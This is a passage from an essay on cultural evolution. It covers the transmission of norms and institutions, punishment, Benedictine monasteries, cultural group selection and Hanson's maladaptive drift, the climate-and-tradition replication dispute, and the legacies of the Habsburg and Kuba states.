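| Chance that a child keeps the parents' religion | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Children who switch, as a share of all children | 3.6% | 8.1% |

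The minority grows from 10 to 14.5 per cent of the population even though it loses more than a third of its own children. The majority has nine times as many children, so the small share who switch to the minority outnumber the children the minority loses. If both groups of parents succeeded equally often, the two flows would cancel and the shares would stay the same.

Minority parents have good reason to make more effort to pass on their religion. If the minority is a tenth of the population, a minority child who copies a random person has a one in ten chance of ending up with the parents' religion, compared with nine in ten for a majority child. As the minority grows, its parents have less reason to make an effort and majority parents have more. The two groups' shares of the population stop changing when both groups of parents are equally successful at passing on their religion directly.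 If that success is proportional to both how much parents care and the share of people with the other religion, the shares settle at half each when both groups care equally. If majority parents care four times as much, the minority's share settles at a fifth.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that children copy people at random. If no majority child ever switched, the same minority would lose 36 per cent of its members each generation. A conformist bias would make majority children less likely to switch than the formula implies. Minority parents can compensate by living near one another or running their own schools, so that more of the people their children meet share their religion.

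### Punishment can sustain almost any norm

People adopt norms by copying others or being taught, but others may also force them to comply. Hagen and Scelza (2024), in *Sex ratios and gender norms*, criticize research on cultural evolution for mostly treating social influence as voluntary deference to high-status people and giving little attention to coercion by the powerful. Ordinary group members also punish one another, which can sustain a norm even when everyone would privately like to break it.

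A hypothetical village of 20 people has a rule against eating a certain fish. The fish is harmless, and eating it brings a benefit of 2. If ten villagers each impose a penalty of 1 on anyone who eats it, a person who breaks the rule gains 2 and loses 10. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the fish is poisonous or whether the rule does anyone any good. The same penalties could make people share their food or go through a painful ceremony.

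Boyd and Richerson's *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992) showed that punishment can keep people doing something costly and useless just as well as it can keep them cooperating. Vallinder concludes that punishment alone cannot explain why a group came to have a cooperative norm instead of some other one.

Villagers also have a reason to leave punishment to others. Suppose each punisher loses 0.5 in time and bad feeling whenever they punish someone. A villager who obeys the rule but never punishes anyone avoids this loss and still enjoys any benefits the rule brings. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good that such people exploit. If villagers gradually stop punishing for this reason, a villager will gain by eating the fish once only one punisher is left.

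The villagers could punish anyone who fails to punish a norm-breaker. This works if they treat that failure as a breach itself and the penalties are large enough. But somebody must then punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end.

The problem may be smaller than it looks, because people only have to punish when someone breaks the rule. If each villager eats the fish by mistake on one day in a hundred, punishers have to act about once every five days, which lowers their payoff by about 0.1 a day. Failures to punish are rarer still, so punishing them takes even less effort. A weak tendency to do as most others do can outweigh such a small disadvantage. Conformity can then support punishment, which in turn supports the norm. This works better for keeping a norm than for starting one, since the first few punishers face many offenders and have no majority behind them.

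People can also reduce the burden of punishing by choosing mild penalties and sharing the work. Hewlett and colleagues describe BaYaka women who laugh together at a man who has boasted, and mimic him. Hadza adults and children mock a child who does not share, and in some forager camps everyone makes sounds of disgust. Hewlett and colleagues use the term *concerted transmission* for many people putting the same pressure on a learner. It differs from conformist bias because the group, not the learner, decides what the learner should adopt. The ridicule punishes the offender and teaches the norm to every child who hears it. It also fits Heyes's observation that people in small-scale societies seldom make large sacrifices to punish strangers. Larger societies can assign punishment to officials.

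Kido and Takezawa used simulations to test which moral codes help cooperation spread in groups of 16 people. Each code was fixed and put some value on cooperating and some on punishing people who did not, but how much people cared about the code could evolve. Cooperation spread most readily under codes that stressed punishment. Under one code that put the highest possible value on cooperating and a moderate value on punishing, only about 3 per cent of people cooperated. This was probably because people who cared strongly about such a code cooperated even when others exploited them, and so left fewer descendants. Widespread punishment probably helped by making cooperation worthwhile even for selfish people. Conformity could also support cooperation, provided that people were already fairly conformist for other reasons.

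### How a warning becomes a prohibition

Even if punishment can sustain almost any norm, the norm has to arise before anyone can enforce it. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025), Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols show that a norm can develop out of practical advice without anyone intending to create it.

Adults in the United States took part in chains of four generations, with 90 participants per generation in each of five scenarios. The first generation read about an island where creatures called Glerks live. In one scenario, it was unsafe for Glerks to eat purple berries because the berries were poisonous. The other scenarios involved freezing rivers, weak branches, snakes and tigers. None of the texts mentioned a rule or a punishment.

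Participants imagined that they were Glerk parents and wrote the message they would give a child about the island. They then rated statements such as "It is forbidden for Glerks to eat purple berries" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Each participant in the next generation read one of these messages, chosen at random, instead of the original text, and then completed the same two tasks. A separate baseline group rated the statements after reading the original text but wrote no message.

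| Average rating | Baseline group | Fourth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Eating, swimming, etc. is forbidden | 3.48 | 4.32 |
| Glerks are punished for it | 3.21 | 3.82 |

On both questions, opinion moved from just below the midpoint of the scale (3.5) to above it. Participants still thought the action unsafe, though slightly less so than at the start.

Partington and colleagues attribute the change to two biases:

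- *Biased pedagogy.* Teachers want to be brief as well as useful. "Don't eat the purple berries" is enough to keep a child safe, so some teachers leave out the poison.
- *Deontic inference.* "Deontic" means having to do with what people must, may or must not do. A learner who hears only "Don't" cannot tell whether it is advice or a rule, and tends to take it as a rule.

The first bias can have a large effect even when it is weak, because the loss is hard to reverse. Learners who never hear the reason for a norm cannot pass it on when they become teachers. If one teacher in five leaves out the reason in each generation, 41 per cent of learners still hear it after four generations and only 11 per cent after ten.

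Four further studies varied the starting text or the audience. In one, Glerks merely disliked the berries because they found them icky. By the fourth generation, participants had come to see eating them as forbidden and unsafe, and the "unsafe" rating had risen from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62. Participants who received only an instruction rated the berries as more strictly forbidden than those who also received a reason.

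In another study, the berries were dangerous only to the Hibbles, a different group on the island. Glerk parents at first saw no reason to forbid the berries, but as the detail about the Hibbles dropped out of the messages, many participants ended up telling Glerk children not to eat the berries. A rule can therefore spread to people who never faced the original danger.

A third text began with the rule that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries and gave no reason for it. The prohibition remained strong, but some participants inferred that the berries were unsafe and passed this on as a fact. In the last study, participants addressed a newcomer instead of a child. Ratings of prohibition and punishment rose again, but ratings of whether Glerks were permitted to eat the berries did not change significantly.

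These later studies are less secure than the first because each used a single text about purple berries and yielded between 71 and 79 complete chains, compared with 368 in the first. The participants in all five studies were English-speaking American adults, who had already learned to expect rules from their own society. They read one message from a stranger and could not ask why, hear a second opinion or try a berry. They only said whether imaginary creatures would be punished, which is easier than punishing a neighbour. The studies tested only prohibitions, so they do not show whether a duty to help others could arise in the same way.

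The experiments still make it plausible that a rule can outlive its reason even when each teacher passes on the instruction correctly. Partington and colleagues suggest that handshaking may have begun as a way to show that neither person held a weapon, and that people went on teaching the gesture after they had stopped mentioning weapons. The results for the icky and the forbidden berries suggest that people may also supply a new reason when the old one is missing, so the explanation a community now gives for a rule may not be why the rule began. Mothers in Komodo say that parrotfish upsets a baby's stomach, but this doesn't establish that anyone ever saw it happen.

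Once the reason for a rule is lost, people have less to say in its defense when someone challenges it. That helps them drop a taboo that no longer protects anyone. But Partington and colleagues point out that it can also make it easier to dismantle a rule that still matters, such as a procedural convention that protects a democracy.

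## What institutions add to transmission, and what selects among them

The parrotfish taboo in Komodo lasts as long as enough mothers happen to teach it, since nobody has the job of passing it on or of noticing if they stop. An institution gives such duties to particular people. Some keep records or train newcomers, others enforce the rules for pay, and when one leaves, someone else takes over the post. Members also repeat rituals on fixed days and follow agreed procedures for changing the rules.

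Benedictine monks have done all of these things for nearly 1,500 years. They are a useful case because they have no children to pass their norms to, so a monastery lasts only if its members can turn strangers into monks.

### A monastery and its book

Around 540, Benedict of Nursia wrote a short Rule for the monks of Monte Cassino, a monastery south-east of Rome. Under the Rule, a man who wants to join spends a year as a novice with a senior monk and hears the whole text read aloud three times. He then writes out a promise to obey it, and the monastery keeps the written promise even if he later leaves. The monks keep hearing the Rule throughout their lives so that nobody can plead ignorance. They also sing all 150 psalms every week.

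When an abbot dies, the monks choose another, and the Rule already sets out what he must do. If they pick someone because he will tolerate their vices, the local bishop or neighbouring abbots may replace him.

An offender in the monastery first gets two private warnings and then a public rebuke. If he persists, he has to eat and pray apart from the others, and eventually the abbot may expel him. The abbot has less reason than an ordinary villager to leave punishment to others, because it is his duty and the monastery supports him while he does it. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, describes another incentive to punish. Many communities that share a natural resource let the people who punish offenders keep the fines.

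Benedict also provided for change. He laid down which psalms to sing on which day, but allowed a different order as long as the monks sang all 150 in a week. The abbot had to consult all the monks, including the youngest, before deciding important matters. Currie and colleagues call rules about how to make rules a "constitutional" process. With such rules, members can change one part of an institution without renegotiating the rest.

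### What the book left out

Benedict's Rule allowed each monk a pound of bread and a *hemina* of wine a day, and historians still disagree about how much a *hemina* was. When the Lombards attacked Monte Cassino around 580, the monks fled to Rome. According to the eighth-century historian Paul the Deacon, they took the Rule, the weight for the bread and the measure for the wine. Without the weight and the measure, nobody could have been sure how much bread and wine the Rule allowed.

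Monte Cassino then stood empty for well over a century. A book can survive such a gap, but a practice that monks learn only from one another is lost unless monks elsewhere keep it up.

The Rule listed psalms but not their melodies, which monks learned by ear. In the eleventh century the monk Guido of Arezzo developed a way of writing notes on lines, and claimed that it cut a singer's training from ten years to one or two. Judgement was harder to write down. Benedict largely let the abbot decide how severe a punishment should be, or how much extra food to give men doing heavy work. A new abbot could learn to make such decisions well only by watching an experienced one.

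Benedict's written Rule gave later generations of monks something to check their habits against. In 1098 a group of monks founded a new monastery at Cîteaux, in Burgundy, because they thought their old one had strayed from the Rule. They could make that complaint only because they could still read the Rule.

### Three teachers instead of one

An institution can also give each newcomer several teachers. Suppose instead that each generation has only one teacher, who passes on a rule correctly nine times in ten. The chance that the rule survives ten generations intact is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

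Now suppose that each generation hears the rule from three teachers, who make their mistakes independently, and adopts the version that at least two of them give. That version is right with probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

and the chance of surviving ten generations rises to 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75.

Teachers who trained with the same person, or from the same faulty book, will make some of the same mistakes. In the table, each teacher is still right nine times in ten, but all three make some or all of their errors together.

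| Teachers in each generation | Accuracy per generation | Chance of surviving ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 0.35 |
| Three, with independent errors | 97.2% | 0.75 |
| Three, sharing half of their errors | 94.2% | 0.55 |
| Three, sharing all of their errors | 90% | 0.35 |

Five independent teachers would raise the chance to 0.92, but if all the teachers share half their errors, no number of teachers can raise it above 0.60. If each teacher is right only 40 per cent of the time, following the majority of three reduces accuracy to 35 per cent.

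A written text can also keep each generation from inheriting the mistakes of the one before. If every generation goes back to the original book and understands it correctly nine times in ten, the tenth generation has the same 90 per cent chance of being right as the first. This requires the book to survive and its words to keep their meaning. The monks needed their wine measure for the second of these.

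The Cistercians, the monastic order that began at Cîteaux, wanted all their abbeys to sing from identical books, which meant that any error in the books would spread to every abbey. They took their melodies from Metz, a city with a reputation for preserving the old chant. A generation later, leading Cistercians decided that the Metz version was corrupt and revised it. Comparing one abbey's books with another's could not have revealed the fault, since they all had the same melodies.

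*What makes us smart* (2023) credits political, legal and scientific institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds". The arithmetic above implies that they can do this only if they keep some people's judgements separate, as courts do when judges who took no part in a trial hear the appeal.

Learners can also do better than follow the majority if they can tell which teachers are good. Molho, Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?*, describe experiments in which complex techniques often died out when the experimenters assigned teachers at random. In groups of similar size, the techniques could last if learners chose their teachers based on how well they had done. Learners can judge a teacher's success more easily with a wheel or a net than with a law.

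### Why rules improve more slowly than tools

Good records and careful training preserve bad rules as well as good ones, so they do not explain how rules improve. Tools can improve even when their makers do not understand them, as with the hunters' arrows. In one experiment that Molho and colleagues describe, each participant adjusted four weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it travel faster, then passed the result to the next participant. The wheels got faster, but the participants' understanding of them remained poor.

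Molho and colleagues argue that institutions evolve more slowly and less efficiently than tools, for three reasons.

First, a new rule often benefits the people who follow it only once many others do, whereas a better hoe helps the first farmer who uses it. Suppose 20 families trade at a market every Monday, and each gains 1 from every other family it meets there. On Saturdays it would gain 2 from each. If everyone moved to Saturday, every family's gain would double from 19 to 38. But the first family to move would meet nobody and gain nothing. A family does better by moving only when at least seven of the other 19 have already moved, since it then gains 14 on Saturday instead of 12 on Monday.

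Communities also get to test fewer rules than tools. A hundred farmers can try a hundred different hoes in one season, but they all have to use the same market day. To see how a different rule works, they usually have to look at another village.

Finally, it is hard to tell whether a new rule is working, because its effects may take years to appear and people with different interests may judge them differently. In experiments on tools, participants made clear progress when they could easily see how well their tools performed, but little when they could not. People who are unsure also rely more on what others do, which keeps the existing rule in place.

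People may even make change harder than it needs to be. Molho and colleagues report a large experiment in which participants could set the penalties for failing to match what others did. Participants tended to set these too high, which hindered changes that would have benefited them.

The families could avoid the wait for the first seven movers by calling a meeting with the power to bind everyone, and then moving together. Rules for changing rules therefore matter a good deal for whether an institution can improve. How slowly a rule evolves depends on how many people have to change at once. The contrast with tools is not absolute, because a family can change many of its own rules without asking anybody, and a telephone is no use to the only person who has one.

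Nobody has measured the difference in speed. Molho and colleagues propose to test it by having successive participants pass on institutional rules, as they did with the wheel.

### Selection between groups

If a village can try only one rule at a time, people can compare rules only by comparing villages. According to the theory of *cultural group selection*, such differences between groups explain how helpful norms became common. The theory depends on four premises:

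1. Groups have different norms, which their members learned from one another.
2. These differences last in spite of migration, because newcomers conform or because people punish those who do not.
3. Some norms make the groups that hold them more successful.
4. The norms of successful groups spread. Such groups may grow faster, conquer their neighbours, attract migrants or find imitators.

Smith regards it as beyond dispute that larger and better organised groups with better technology have displaced others throughout history, as when farmers replaced foragers. A standard example of conquest is the expansion of the Nuer, herders in what is now South Sudan, who were better organised for war than the neighbouring Dinka. Some Dinka died, but many joined the Nuer, so norms can disappear even when most of the people who held them survive.

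Experiments also provide evidence for migration. Participants in cooperation games could choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Over time, most moved to the group with punishment, where they earned more, and adopted its habits of contributing and punishing.

Selection by conquest and collapse is slow. Suppose that a fifth of the villages in a region have a good rule for sharing water. In each generation, 5 per cent of these villages starve, scatter or lose their land, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and the survivors resettle the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The rule would take 21 generations, or more than 500 years, to reach 90 per cent of villages. These figures are invented, but Smith cites an estimate that cultural traits take upwards of 500 years to spread through conflict between groups. Imitation and migration can spread them faster.

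Successful institutions may also benefit competing groups. *Source-sink behavioural dynamics limit institutional evolution in a group-structured society* (Hébert-Dufresne, Waring and colleagues, 2022) models groups that spend resources promoting a useful behaviour, which then spreads to groups that spend nothing. Suppose a town spends 3 on teaching hygiene and gains 10 from the people who adopt it, for a net gain of 7. Its neighbour spends nothing, but enough of its residents pick up the habit to bring a gain of 8. Other towns that look only at results will then imitate the neighbour and drop the teaching, even though the habit depends on it. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues conclude that good institutions spread best when the behaviour stays in the groups that support it.

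### Reform without rivals

Smith accepts that groups compete, but he disputes the second premise and the idea that groups need rivals to acquire better rules.

Early versions of the theory relied on conformity. People in a religious group, for example, might help one another at their own expense because everyone around them did. But Smith finds little evidence of such conformity in cooperation experiments. Participants more often copy whoever earns most, and since selfish players tend to earn most, cooperation falls.

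Later versions rely instead on people punishing anyone who breaks a norm. But in experiments on why people punish, participants did so when it was likely to make others cooperate with them in future, not simply because someone had broken a rule.

Stated norms may also have little effect on behaviour. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably borrowed from higher-status neighbours, but they invest more in their daughters.

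Smith cites a survey of 60 cultures in which people everywhere approved of helping relatives, helping the group, returning favours and being brave. If punishment can sustain almost any norm, we might expect moral rules to vary much more than this. But Smith concedes that groups with antisocial norms may already have died out, as cultural group selection would predict, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

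Case studies show that groups can develop working rules without defeating or copying a rival. In the 1970s fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, were overfishing. After about ten years of trial and error, they agreed to draw lots for the fishing sites and move to the next site each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took another man's place was easy to catch, because the man whose turn it was would find him there. Water users in California similarly agreed on how to limit groundwater pumping, and neighbouring districts later borrowed their rules.

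These cases prove that people can improve their own institutions, but not how often they do. The cases are famous partly because they succeeded, and Smith acknowledges that large cooperative projects often fail. The fishermen also had help from national law, which gave their cooperative authority over local arrangements.

### What an institution's survival shows

The Monday market could last for centuries even if every family would be better off trading on Saturday. Its survival would show only that no family gains by switching days on its own.

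An institution can also last because it suits the powerful. Spanish and Portuguese colonists in Latin America set up centralised administrations that favoured them and sent wealth back to Europe. Currie and colleagues report that the resulting corruption and arbitrary property rights held back the region's economies for a long time. Molho and colleagues describe how the Ottoman authorities restricted printing because they feared losing power. This made it harder for their state to adopt later inventions.

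Smith suggests that many customs that look harmful, such as witchcraft accusations, may still help people survive or reproduce. Even if he is right, the accused probably don't benefit.

An institution's survival is better evidence that it serves its members if they are free to leave. The players who moved to the group with punishment could have stayed where they were, so their choice suggests that they found it worthwhile. A serf's decision to stay is much weaker evidence, because he would lose his land by leaving. Under Benedict's Rule, a novice can leave at any time in his first year, but a full monk has promised to stay for life. A low dropout rate among novices would therefore be better evidence that monks like the life than a large number of monks staying into old age.

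Currie and colleagues draw on Elinor Ostrom's research, which suggests that people manage shared resources better when the users can decide the rules themselves. These users are also more likely to notice if a rule has stopped working.

### Hanson's case for maladaptive drift

The economist Robin Hanson believes that selection between groups kept human cultures *adaptive*, meaning that their norms helped them last and grow, until a few centuries ago, and that this selection has now nearly stopped. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares cultural evolution to driving on a winding road, where drivers stay on the road only if they see the bends and steer quickly enough for their speed. Hanson thinks that modern cultures are going faster while their steering has become worse.

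| Condition | Three hundred years ago, according to Hanson | Now, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, merging into one that the world's elites share |
| Selection | Frequent war, famine and disease | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Pace of change | World population doubled roughly every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists keep changing norms |

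The villages with the water rule show how this could go wrong. Suppose that peace and food aid reduce the failure rates to 0.25 per cent for villages with the rule and 1 per cent for the rest. Villages without the rule would still be four times as likely to fail, but the rule would now take about 475 generations, or nearly 12,000 years, to spread from 20 to 90 per cent of villages.

Suppose also that in each generation 2 per cent of the villages with the rule drop it because it has gone out of fashion. Under the old failure rates, selection makes up for these losses and the rule settles at about 87 per cent of villages. Under the new rates the rule slowly disappears, even though villages that keep it are still better off. Hanson fears that something similar is happening to norms in general, and he calls it *maladaptive drift*.

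Hanson does not think cultural drift affects everything people learn. Firms can try out new machines and business methods and quickly discard the failures. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, he argues that every cultural feature has a minimum scale at which it can vary. Basic values are hard to vary on a small scale because people punish those who depart from them. This fits the view of Molho and colleagues that rules evolve slowly when many people have to change together.

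Hanson's drift includes more than random cultural drift, which is chance change in how common a trait is. Some of the change he describes is random, but he also suggests that people are returning to their forager ancestors' tastes, which farming societies suppressed, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less work, war and religion.

Hanson's clearest evidence is the fall in birth rates. He expects world population to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups that keep to themselves and have many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, might then take over within a few centuries, since he says they double in number every twenty years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would grow to 13 billion in three hundred years. Hanson takes such groups seriously because they could become so large, but much could go wrong with the projection.

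Hanson also mentions mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation, but this evidence is weaker because these problems could have many causes. He judges whether a norm is adaptive by whether the culture lasts, so it is hard to find out in time whether he is right.

In the later *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift*, he comes to doubt that less variety, weaker selection and a faster pace are enough to explain how fast cultures have decayed. He adds that artists, philosophers and political thinkers saw scientists and businessmen gain status through innovation, and began to compete by proposing great changes too. Unlike engineers, they had little way of finding out whether their changes worked.

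### Maladaptive for whom?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* questions whether cultural drift is a problem for humanity. It argues that if the Amish replace liberal societies because they have more children, selection between cultures is working as it always has. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their own culture that its replacement would destroy, just as Romans who loved Roman culture had reason to resist its fall. He also argued that the collapse of a culture shared by most of the world would cause widespread damage.

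This is a reasonable answer, but if the aim is to preserve what people value, being adaptive is not enough to recommend a norm. Hanson's examples of recent changes include new norms against slavery and corporal punishment, and few people would want the old norms back even if they helped a culture grow. He replies that survival is a "package deal", in which democracy or open inquiry can last only as part of a culture that also maintains its population.

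The forecast is also open to doubt. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a mostly sympathetic essay written after an interview with Hanson, calls the predicted collapse of innovation the weakest part of his argument. Hanson relies on economic models in which fewer people produce fewer new ideas, but Charles Jones, the economist whose paper he cites, wrote that his results were not a forecast. The essay also quotes Robert Boyd, who thinks that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population size. Boyd would worry about a world of 100,000 people, but not much about a decline from 10 billion. Hanson thinks Boyd does not know the relevant economics.

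### Can reform replace selection?

The most serious objection is that people can examine and improve their norms without waiting for bad cultures to die out. Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that we can explain how practices come to suit their purposes without selection among cultural items. The fishermen of Alanya corrected their mistake in about ten years, whereas selection by conquest might have taken five centuries.

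In the village example, suppose that in each generation 10 per cent of villages without the water rule adopt it after discussing its merits, while 2 per cent of those with it drop it. The rule settles at about 83 per cent of villages, even if no village ever fails. Reform can do nearly as well as the old, harsh selection by village failure, provided that people adopt good rules more readily than they abandon them.

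Hanson doubts that they do, writing in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) that the rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". Molho and colleagues' argument partly supports him, since people cannot reason well about rules whose effects they cannot see. The fishermen could tell within a few seasons whether they were catching more fish and quarrelling less. A society that changes how people marry or bring up children may have to wait decades for comparable evidence, and by then much else will have changed. Reform is therefore a good substitute for selection where results are quick and local, as in fisheries and irrigation, but it is less reliable for the family and moral norms that worry Hanson most.

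But selection between groups was never a reliable guide to such norms either. If a norm takes 500 years to spread through conflict, the conditions that made it useful may change before it becomes common. Hanson can reply that conditions used to change more slowly. He has shown that the old process had more variety and harsher penalties, but he has not shown that it worked well.

Hanson no longer wants to restart it. In *The End Of Culture*, he calls a return to the harsh world of the past, or a world split into isolated groups, "terrible or infeasible". He now favours steering culture deliberately, which would require people to learn how to manage cultures, build more competent governments and value adaptation more. The psychologist B. F. Skinner and others had already called for societies to design their own cultures. In *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture*, Hanson objects that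 none of them explained how to make leaders pursue that goal instead of serving themselves and their allies.

He suggests letting people bet on how well a small group will do in the long run. The group's leaders would be rewarded when the market estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell. This would give leaders a motive to care about the distant future, but traders would still have to judge the effects of norms long before anyone could observe them.

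## How long norms and institutions last

A norm and the institution that taught it can end at different times, so how long each lasts is a separate question. The Habsburg Empire broke up in 1918, but people in its former lands may still trust their courts more than people across the old border do. In Paris, the ordinance against women wearing trousers outlasted the behaviour it was meant to enforce.

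### Traditions from stable climates

Some norms vanish quickly, while others last for centuries. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) describe how the Puritans who settled Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century gave up their traditional values for privateering and large-scale slavery. The village of Peri, on the island of Manus, replaced its customs with European ones within a generation. Small groups can also lose practices when their numbers fall, as the Northern Aché may have lost dance and lullabies. But other research that Giuliano and Nunn cite traces anti-Semitic attitudes in German towns over 600 years, and finds that they persisted less in towns with dynamic economies or more outside trade.

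One possible reason for such differences comes from Rogers's model, in which more people copy their elders when the environment is stable. If this holds for real societies, people whose ancestors lived in stable climates should value tradition more and abandon it more slowly.

To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used estimates of past temperatures, mostly from tree rings. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into 70 generations of 20 years each and the map into squares about 555 kilometres across. For each square, they calculated the average temperature in every generation, then used the standard deviation of the 70 averages as the square's score. If generations alternated between 0.2 degrees above normal and 0.2 below, the square would score 0.2. Each ethnic group received the score of its traditional homeland, and each country received the average score of its people's ancestors. The average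 country scores 0.25.

The table shows what goes with a score one standard deviation higher, which is about 0.1 degrees.

| What they measured | Who was in the sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stated importance of tradition, from 1 to 6, between countries | 74 countries | 0.20 lower |
| The same, between ethnic groups in one country | 112,174 people from 178 groups | 0.08 lower |
| Whether a married daughter of an immigrant mother in the United States had a husband of the same origin | 34,045 women with mothers from 105 countries | 4.4 percentage points lower (average 32%) |
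| Whether Native Americans spoke an Indigenous language at home | 116,537 people from 19 groups | 12 percentage points lower (average 18%) |

The last row leaves out the 1930 census and comes from Giuliano and Nunn's 2024 reply to critics, *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Stabler Climate Means Stronger Traditions* illustrates the pattern with the Hopi, whose climate and culture changed little, and the Chippewa, who saw more change in both.

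Giuliano and Nunn compared immigrants' children living in the same American city, so the city's climate and economy cannot explain the result. The effect was weaker for sons than for daughters. When they identified a son's origin by his father's birthplace, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

On average, a country with 10 percentage points more of its women in the labour force than another in 1970 still had about 3 points more in 2012. The estimated remaining gap is 6.6 points for the country with the most stable ancestral climate and zero for the one with the least stable. Polygamy and cousin marriage also persisted less where ancestral climates had varied more.

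People's ratings of tradition differ less than half as much between ethnic groups within a country as between countries. Some of the difference between countries may therefore reflect things that people in a country share, such as schools and laws. However, errors in matching people to ancestral homelands could also make the difference between ethnic groups look smaller than it is.

### A dispute over text and code

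In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the original article's description of its tests on individuals with the code and found that the two often did not match. When they corrected the code to match the description, the effect of climate was almost always smaller and no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. In the *Economic Inquiry* version, published under the same title, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) put this more mildly, calling the relationship "more nuanced".

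Giuliano and Nunn answer that the code did what they intended and that some of their wording was imprecise. In a correction to the article, they changed the wording on six points but did not change any estimates.

One of those changes concerned a test of whether Americans of foreign ancestry spoke a language other than English at home. The test had to leave out people whose ancestors already spoke English. According to the original article, it left out people from countries where English is an official language. That rule would have excluded Indians, Pakistanis and Filipinos, but the code kept them. The correction instead describes the excluded groups as ancestries for which English is both an official language and the language of instruction in higher education.

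Giuliano and Nunn have a good argument for keeping these groups, since the groups traditionally speak other languages. But the result depends on including them. In one re-run that does, a one-standard-deviation increase in climatic instability is associated with a fall of about 3 percentage points in the share speaking a foreign language, which averages 12 per cent. Without the groups that Bertoli and colleagues would drop, the difference is practically zero.

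Giuliano and Nunn put more weight on whether children speak their parents' language, because they consider it a more direct test of transmission. The pattern holds for language even without the disputed groups. Having a father who speaks a foreign language raises a child's chance of speaking one by about 53 percentage points if the ancestral climate was one standard deviation more stable than average, and by about 36 points if it was one standard deviation less stable.

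The critics also wanted to leave out rural Americans, whose locations they regarded as missing because the data give location codes only to metropolitan areas. Giuliano and Nunn had treated all rural areas as one location, so a villager in Vermont counted as a neighbour of one in Arizona. When they separated rural areas by state, the results hardly changed. Leaving rural people out weakened some of the results on Indigenous languages considerably, but these weaker results are hard to interpret because the sample was much smaller, with 65 per cent of the people in the main test removed and the number of ethnic groups reduced from 83 to 30.

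Many economics journals now check that an author's code reproduces the published numbers. Bertoli, Loper and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody systematically checks whether the code does what the article describes.

The replication covered only the tests on individuals, so the dispute does not affect the comparison between countries. But that comparison is the most open to other explanations, because countries with unstable ancestral climates also tend to be richer and further from the equator. Giuliano and Nunn control for both, as far as their measures permit. Their study makes a link between stable conditions and tradition more believable, but its estimates depend too much on analytical choices to establish how strong the link is.

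### Trust across a vanished border

An institution's norms might also outlast it. The old Habsburg border cuts through Montenegro, Poland, Romania, Serbia and Ukraine. In each country, people on both sides of it have had the same national laws, courts and police for about a century. *The empire is dead, long live the empire!*, by Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, uses a 2006 survey to compare people living within 200 kilometres of the border. Those on the formerly Habsburg side trusted the courts and the police more, and both were less corrupt there.

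The proposed explanation is that Habsburg officials earned this trust. *The Empire Is Dead Long Live the Empire*, a column about the research, quotes a historian's description of the Habsburg bureaucracy as "fairly honest, quite hard-working, and generally high-minded". Other empires in Eastern Europe did not have this reputation.

Becker and colleagues checked whether something other than Habsburg rule could have produced the difference. They moved the border on the map to places where it had never run, to see whether a similar gap would appear there. They also looked at differences in geography, differences that predated Habsburg rule, and how far people trusted one another. The results supported an effect of the empire on trust in officials.

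The survey took place 88 years after the empire ended, about three or four generations later. That is long enough for an inherited attitude to fade. If each generation kept half of the difference it inherited, 6 per cent of the original difference would remain after four generations. If each kept 80 per cent, 41 per cent would remain. So either families passed the attitude on very faithfully or something kept renewing it.

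Experience with local officials could have renewed it. People who expect honest treatment are more likely to complain when a policeman asks for a bribe, and a policeman who expects complaints is less likely to ask. Honesty and corruption are both equilibria, so either can last. The lower corruption on the Habsburg side fits this explanation. If it is right, people may trust their courts simply because the courts are better, and the empire's legacy would lie as much in how officials work as in what citizens believe.

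### The Kuba and the Lele

The Kuba Kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, seems to have had the opposite effect. An outsider named Shyaam founded it, probably in the 1620s, by uniting a group of villages and small chieftaincies. It had taxes, police, juries and several levels of appeal. Anyone who brought a case deposited 700 cowrie shells, and a convicted defendant could appeal for a further 150. The Lele, who lived across the Kasai river, descended from the same migrants as the kingdom's central peoples but never formed a state. The anthropologist Mary Douglas reported that nobody in a Lele village could give orders and expect others to obey.

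Lowes, Nunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolution of Culture and Institutions*, tested how well descendants of the Kuba and neighbouring peoples followed rules. All 499 participants lived in Kananga, a city about 300 kilometres by road from the Kuba capital, so they had the same courts and police.

Each participant sat alone in a tent with 30 banknotes, worth two or three days' wages in total, and a die with three black sides and three white. Before each roll, participants chose in their heads which colour stood for themselves and which for another party, such as a fellow citizen or the provincial government. They then put a note in the winning party's envelope. Nobody could know whether any one person had cheated, but honest players would give away 15 notes on average.

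| Group | People | Average number of notes given away |
|---|---|---|
| All non-Kuba participants | 419 | 10.2 |
| Lele | 44 | 9.8 |
| All Kuba | 80 | 9.1 |
| Central Kuba, who share the Lele's ancestry | 61 | 8.4 |

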